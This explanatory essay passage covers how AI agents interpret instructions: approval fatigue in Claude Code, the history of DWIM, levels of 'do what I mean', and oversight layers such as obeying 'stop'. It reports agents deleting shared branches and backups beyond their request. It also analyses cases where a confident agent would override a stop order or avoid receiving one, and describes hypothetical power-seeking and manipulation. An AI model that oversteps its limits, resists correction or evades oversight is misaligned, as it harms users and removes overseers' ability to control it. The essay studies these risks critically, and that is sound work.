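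CLEAT's users were simulated. Training this way requires the same user to have the same conversation many times, which no real customer would do. Simulated users also don't get tired of answering questions.

### When people stop reading the questions

Every question takes time and breaks the user's concentration. Too many can also make the agent's work worse, since *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that unneeded answers fill the agent's context with irrelevant material. Questions do the most harm when people answer them without thinking.

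Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

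Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment on the later page is better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, but the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue.

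Asking for approval can be worse than acting without it if the user doesn't read the request. Suppose an agent's actions are right 90% of the time, with the earlier values of 10 for a right action, −40 for a wrong one and −3 for an interruption. Acting without approval is worth 5 on average. Asking is worth 6 if the user catches every wrong action, but about 2.5 if the user catches 13.6% of them. With these numbers, asking is better only if the user catches more than three quarters of the wrong actions.

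Tired users also switch the prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have instead used an automatic check, which lets ordinary commands through and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond the request. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in this result, but it also reports that the check missed 17% of cases in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. In the cases it missed, the check usually detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to shared code, hasn't agreed to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live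 systems themselves.

Users examine some requests for approval more closely than others. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. Plans may be wrong more often, but they are also easier to judge because they describe the whole task in terms the user cares about. Asking a few questions about important choices is likely to get better answers than asking many about individual commands.

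### Alternatives to asking

An agent can often avoid both a risky guess and an interruption by doing less. When LookOut couldn't tell the exact time of a meeting from an email, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the user to fill in the rest. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic describes an agent that deleted the shared copies after such a request. If it had deleted only the local copies and the user wanted both gone, the user could have asked for the rest.

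The agent can also make its action reversible. Saving the cleaned list as a new file makes a mistake less harmful, which is why the threshold fell from 0.94 to 0.80 in the first example. This works only if somebody notices the mistake in time and the original still exists. PocketOS had backups, but the agent could delete them too, so the backup has to be kept where the agent can't change or delete it.

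A preview shows the result before it takes effect. "I'll remove these 14 people" is easier to check than "Should I remove people who have left?", because the secretary may recognise a name that shouldn't be there. A list of 2,000 names would be no better than a long run of approval prompts, so the agent could show only the doubtful cases, such as people who left but still pay a subscription.

Good timing can make a question less of a burden. Horvitz found that people spent longer on longer emails before they were ready to schedule anything, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with them. An agent can do the work that every interpretation of the request requires and ask its questions together, as long as it asks before taking a step that depends on the answers.

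The secretary's full request was to clean up the members list and send it to the printer. The agent can clean a copy without asking, because the original stays unchanged. If the printer is an outside firm, the agent can't take back members' addresses once it has sent them, so it should first show the secretary the finished list and the firm's name, and ask whether to send it.

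## How far a system should depart from its instructions

An agent that asks good questions still needs a rule for how much weight to give the user's exact words. The rule could be to follow them literally, correct obvious slips, serve the purpose behind them, or do what the user would want if better informed.

### DWIM

The phrase "do what I mean" comes from DWIM, a program that Warren Teitelman wrote for the programming language Lisp. Teitelman (2008), in *History of Interlisp*, dates the program to 1970, while Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* gives 1968. Years earlier, a Fortran compiler had rejected one of his programs and reported that a keyword was misspelled. Teitelman thought that a compiler able to recognise the misspelling should have accepted the word and carried on.

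When Lisp found no definition for a name, DWIM compared the name with a list of known ones and counted the letters that differed, allowing more differences in longer words. It didn't count doubled letters or a single swap of neighbouring letters as differences. DWIM would probably change VONS to CONS, but it left CONZ alone because CONS and COND were equally close.

*Automatic Error Correction*, a chapter of an Interlisp manual, shows a factorial function with five mistakes, including ITIMS for ITIMES and an 8 where the user forgot to press shift for a bracket. DWIM repaired all five while the function ran, and the function returned the right answer. None of these repairs required information about the function's purpose.

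Users could choose how often DWIM asked before making a correction. In "cautious" mode, it asked before changing a function the user had written, but if the user didn't answer within a short time, it went ahead with most corrections. In "trusting" mode, it made most changes without asking. In both modes, it asked about digits typed by mistake for brackets inside a function. Teitelman recalls that people would start a computation, get coffee and come back to find it finished, with several corrections made.

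The manual argues that a wrong guess did no harm. The program had already stopped with an error, so the user would have had to step in anyway, and could undo DWIM's change. A footnote allows one exception, in which a wrong correction starts something destructive before the user can interrupt, but says this hadn't happened yet.

*DWIM*, an entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, describes a system that departed too far from its instructions. Teitelman had added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. A programmer typed `delete *$` to remove old backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There weren't any, so DWIM interpreted the command as `delete *` and began to delete every file on the disk. The programmer stopped it after losing about half a dozen files. In Lisp, DWIM had guessed where the program would otherwise have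 failed, but here the command was valid and the right response was to delete nothing.

Critics also complained that DWIM was tuned to Teitelman's own typing mistakes. Gabriel and Steele write in *Evolution of Lisp* that these critics joked that the name stood for "Do What Teitelman Means", and that users of a rival Lisp claimed to prefer "Don't Do What I Didn't Mean". Gabriel and Steele don't judge whether the complaint was fair. The manual reports that DWIM almost never made a wrong correction for about fifty users, but it gives no counts and presents the view of the people who built the system.

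### Levels of "do what I mean"

DWIM had no model of why a user was writing a program. *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an Arbital article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes systems that have progressively more information about their users. For example, a system that is asked to cure cancer but has no model of the user may propose plans that remove the cancer but kill the patient, and somebody has to veto them.

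The table applies the levels to the club secretary's request, "Clean up the members list and send it to the printer."

| Level | What the system models | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| No understanding of intentions | Only the task | It may merge two members who are both called J. Smith, so the secretary has to check every effect |
| Do what you don't know I dislike | What people generally care about | It keeps the two J. Smiths apart and saves a copy of the old list |
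| Do what you know I understood | What the secretary expects to happen | It reports that 240 names will remain, because the secretary probably expects about 300 |
| Do what I know I mean | Why the secretary wants the list | It works out that the list is for name badges and leaves out the addresses |
| Do what I don't know I mean | Facts that might change the secretary's mind | It warns that the hall has cancelled the dinner, so nobody may need badges |
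| Extrapolated volition | What the secretary would want with more knowledge and better judgement | It decides that a wiser secretary would give up printed badges altogether, and cancels the order |

A better model of the user saves work because more of the system's plans are acceptable the first time. It can also help the system catch problems the user would never have thought to mention, such as the double charges in the online shop's checkout.

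But a system that uses a detailed model of a person to choose its plans has a very complicated goal, which is harder to train and more likely to break. An accurate model of how people think would also help the system deceive them if something else went wrong. Arbital suggests that it may be safer to use such models only to flag problems in plans that a simpler method has produced. A system following this advice would warn the user about the cancelled dinner but would not cancel the order itself.

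### The case for literal instructions and direct control

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought it was a mistake to seek machines that understand people better. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, written in the late 1970s, he argued that formal languages protect their users, because the few simple rules a formal text must obey exclude a great deal of nonsense that people hardly notice in ordinary language. He doubted that instructing machines in English would save work, since changing the interface can add work for both the person and the machine.

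Suppose the secretary writes, "Take off everyone who has left, and keep everyone who has paid for this year." This sounds sensible. As two formal conditions, it becomes:

```
left(m) → not on_list(m)
paid(m) → on_list(m)
```

If a member paid in January and left in March, a solver can show that no list satisfies both conditions. An agent that reads the English instruction will probably produce a list anyway, and the secretary may never learn that the conditions conflicted.

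Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as difficult to make as to use. Language models now write working programs from English, so the difficulty of making such machines is no longer a good objection. But his point about hidden nonsense still holds, because the better a system is at finding a reasonable meaning in its instructions, the less often its users discover that what they wrote didn't make sense.

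Ben Shneiderman, who studied how people use computers, defended user control for a different reason. In the debate *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), he argued that people take responsibility for their decisions when they can see what a system is doing and predict what it will do next. He favoured "direct manipulation", in which users point at objects on a screen, see the effect within a tenth of a second and can reverse it.

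One of Shneiderman's examples plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders as points on a chart. Some of the points formed unexpected lines, which looked like a bug in the program. These points turned out to represent people arrested in drug raids in one county, whom officials had given treatment plans at the same time. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern a person might see.

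Pattie Maes, who built software agents at MIT, replied that people had too much to keep track of. Direct manipulation dated from a time when trained users worked on a single computer and had put every file there themselves. By 1997, users faced a network that changed constantly, and many had no training. Overloaded people delegate to assistants, and Maes expected them to delegate to software too. Her group's Letizia tracked what someone read on the web and followed links ahead of them to find pages that might interest them.

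Maes also suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague used it to photograph the debate, and almost every picture was out of focus because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, the colleague who used it, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design that gave too little feedback.

Maes was right that people would delegate, and nobody could direct each of the thousands of edits a coding agent makes. But the out-of-focus photographs show what people lose when they can't see how a system has interpreted what they want. Delegation and direct control combine well when an agent shows its changes and lets the user reverse them.

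### Hidden goals and checked instructions

A 2018 proposal separates the two kinds of system by where the goal comes from. A "do what we say" system is given a written goal, while a "do what we mean" system has to infer the goal as a hidden variable. Inverse reward design is an example of the second kind, because it treats a written reward as evidence about the true one. This definition is too broad, as its author later acknowledged. A robot that doesn't know the location of its tools also reasons about a hidden variable. The distinction depends on how the system connects the variable to what people say and do.

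The same proposal warns against relying on the inferred goal alone, because the outcome can be arbitrarily bad if the true goal depends on something the system has never considered. The proposal therefore discusses adding a "do what we say" layer for safety. The system would normally pursue the goal it has inferred, but it would shut down when asked, even if it were certain that the request was a mistake.

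Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, gives instructions a larger role. Herd proposes an artificial general intelligence (AI that can pursue goals and keep learning on its own) whose central goal is to "do what I mean and check". It would learn what people tend to mean by their words, but it wouldn't aim to give them whatever it thought they wanted.

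Herd compares the system to a good employee. When first asked for a report, the employee repeats back which one it is, where the figures will come from and when it will be ready. When asked to sell more of one product, the employee doesn't do so by taking sales from another. An employee who is sure the boss badly wants a holiday still doesn't arrange one without asking. An employee told to set up a European division consults the boss before spending the budget, because a large commitment limits what the boss can decide later.

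Building such a system doesn't require anyone to specify human values for the distant future, and people can stop or correct it as they learn more. Herd estimated in 2024 that language models understood what people meant more than 90% of the time. That may be true of ordinary conversation, but the agents in UnderspecBench usually went wrong when instructions described the target only vaguely, so checking seems at least as important as understanding.

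Herd also describes how the goal could go wrong. A very capable system might seize power to make sure it could carry out every future order, or manipulate people into giving the orders it preferred. Wanting to follow future instructions also conflicts with shutting down. Herd hopes that AI will improve slowly enough for people to find such problems by asking the system questions, and to rebuild it when they don't like the answers. Even if that works, whoever gives the instructions holds a great deal of power.

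### When the system is nearly always right

Checking works only if people keep doing it. Arbital describes a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", in which a system is so often right that its users stop looking for the rare cases in which it is very wrong.

More mistakes can get through with a more accurate system if its user checks it less carefully. Suppose one agent misreads 5% of requests and its wary user catches 90% of the mistakes, so 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, get through. A better agent misreads only 1%, but its user has relaxed and catches only 5% of the mistakes, so 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.95%, get through. These figures are invented, but a 5% catch rate is realistic. Testers in Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts refused dangerous commands about that often late in a session.

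This objection disappears at a high enough accuracy, so it isn't a reason to make systems less accurate. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a year and is right 99% of the time makes ten mistakes a year. If it were right 99.999999% of the time, the figure Arbital uses for contrast, it would make one mistake in 100,000 years. Between these two levels of accuracy, designers can reserve checks for irreversible actions.

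### When the system is sure it knows better

A system that is trying to learn what someone wants has a reason to accept corrections, because a correction is evidence. This reason weakens as the system becomes more confident. Once the system has learned all it thinks it can from a person, it gains nothing by deferring to that person, which researchers call the problem of fully updated deference.

Suppose an agent is about to send the members list when the secretary tells it to stop. Sending the list is worth 10 if the secretary really wants it sent and −10 if not, and stopping is worth 0. The secretary says "stop" in 90% of the cases where sending would be a mistake, and in 10% of the cases where it would be fine. Bayes' rule gives these results:

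| Confidence in sending, before "stop" | Confidence after "stop" | Expected value of sending anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14% | −7.1 |
| 90% | 50% | 0 |
| 99% | 92% | 8.3 |

An agent that was more than 90% sure would send the list anyway. If its confidence were accurate, this would usually be what the secretary wanted. But the agent may be confident only because it has never considered the real reason for the order, such as a request from members to keep their addresses private. Repeating the order may not help if the agent attributes every repetition to the same misunderstanding. Assistance games have this weakness when the person's true goal isn't among those the machine considers.

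The "do what we say" layer removes "stop" from the calculation, so the agent obeys the order regardless of what it believes. In the last row, obeying gives up an average of 8.3 if the agent's confidence is accurate. If that confidence is unfounded and the two possibilities were equally likely before the order, the order makes it 90% likely that sending is a mistake, and obeying avoids an average loss of 8. These amounts are close, but the secretary can restart an agent that stopped needlessly and can't recall a list that a firm has already received.

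A rule that an agent must obey "stop" isn't enough, because the agent could obey every such order and still avoid receiving one, for example by sending the list at night. The rule also has to forbid the agent from hiding its plans or making itself harder to interrupt.

### What people chose and what they would have chosen

A system may be right about what someone would want and still be wrong to act on it. Suppose the secretary lists members by date of joining, and the system correctly predicts that the secretary will prefer alphabetical order after a year of complaints. For now, the secretary has still chosen to list them by date. If the system changes the order, the secretary loses the chance to decide, and the system's prediction becomes harder to test.

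Arbital argues that the system should usually warn the user instead of acting on its prediction. It can mention the likely complaints without changing the order it was given. But the system can steer a decision by choosing which facts to mention, and Arbital also cautions that the arguments of a much more intelligent system could be harmful to hear.

Respect for the secretary's choice can settle matters that are the secretary's own business, but not whether to publish the addresses of members who asked for privacy, because that decision isn't the secretary's alone.

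### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers now publish their own answers to these questions. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions. The new version has five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. It also adds a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, according to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. This principle resembles the "do what we say" layer.

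Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, covers many of the same topics, with everyday examples. The table compares it with OpenAI's Model Spec, using the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Literal or liberal reading | Use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people intend | Avoid both extremes: offer several options for "a word that means happy", but don't rewrite an essay's content when asked to improve its flow |
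| Unstated standards | Follow relevant social and professional norms | Meet standards the user wouldn't think to mention, such as keeping to the same programming language |
| User autonomy | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves | Raise concerns about the way a user wants a bug fixed, then fix it that way |

Both documents call for something close to "do what I know I mean", with the system warning the user instead of silently overriding instructions. OpenAI also ranks instructions by source in a "chain of command", placing its own rules above those of developers and users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which describes the previous version, called for models to follow the letter and spirit of higher-ranking instructions. It also called for agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects.

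Mowshowitz (2025), in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, agreed that a system has to follow the spirit of its rules to work well, but warned of where this could lead in very capable systems. He compared the risk to Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which robots built to protect individual people conclude that they should manage humanity as a whole.

Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. According to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow the new Spec and is exploring new ways to train them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

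An agent fixing a small bug on a Friday evening might discover a second fault that will cause an overnight job to corrupt customer records. The user asked for one repair and won't read messages until Monday. Reporting the second fault follows the instruction but doesn't save the records, while repairing it changes a live system that the user never mentioned. The agent might pause the job instead, if it has permission and the user can easily restart it.
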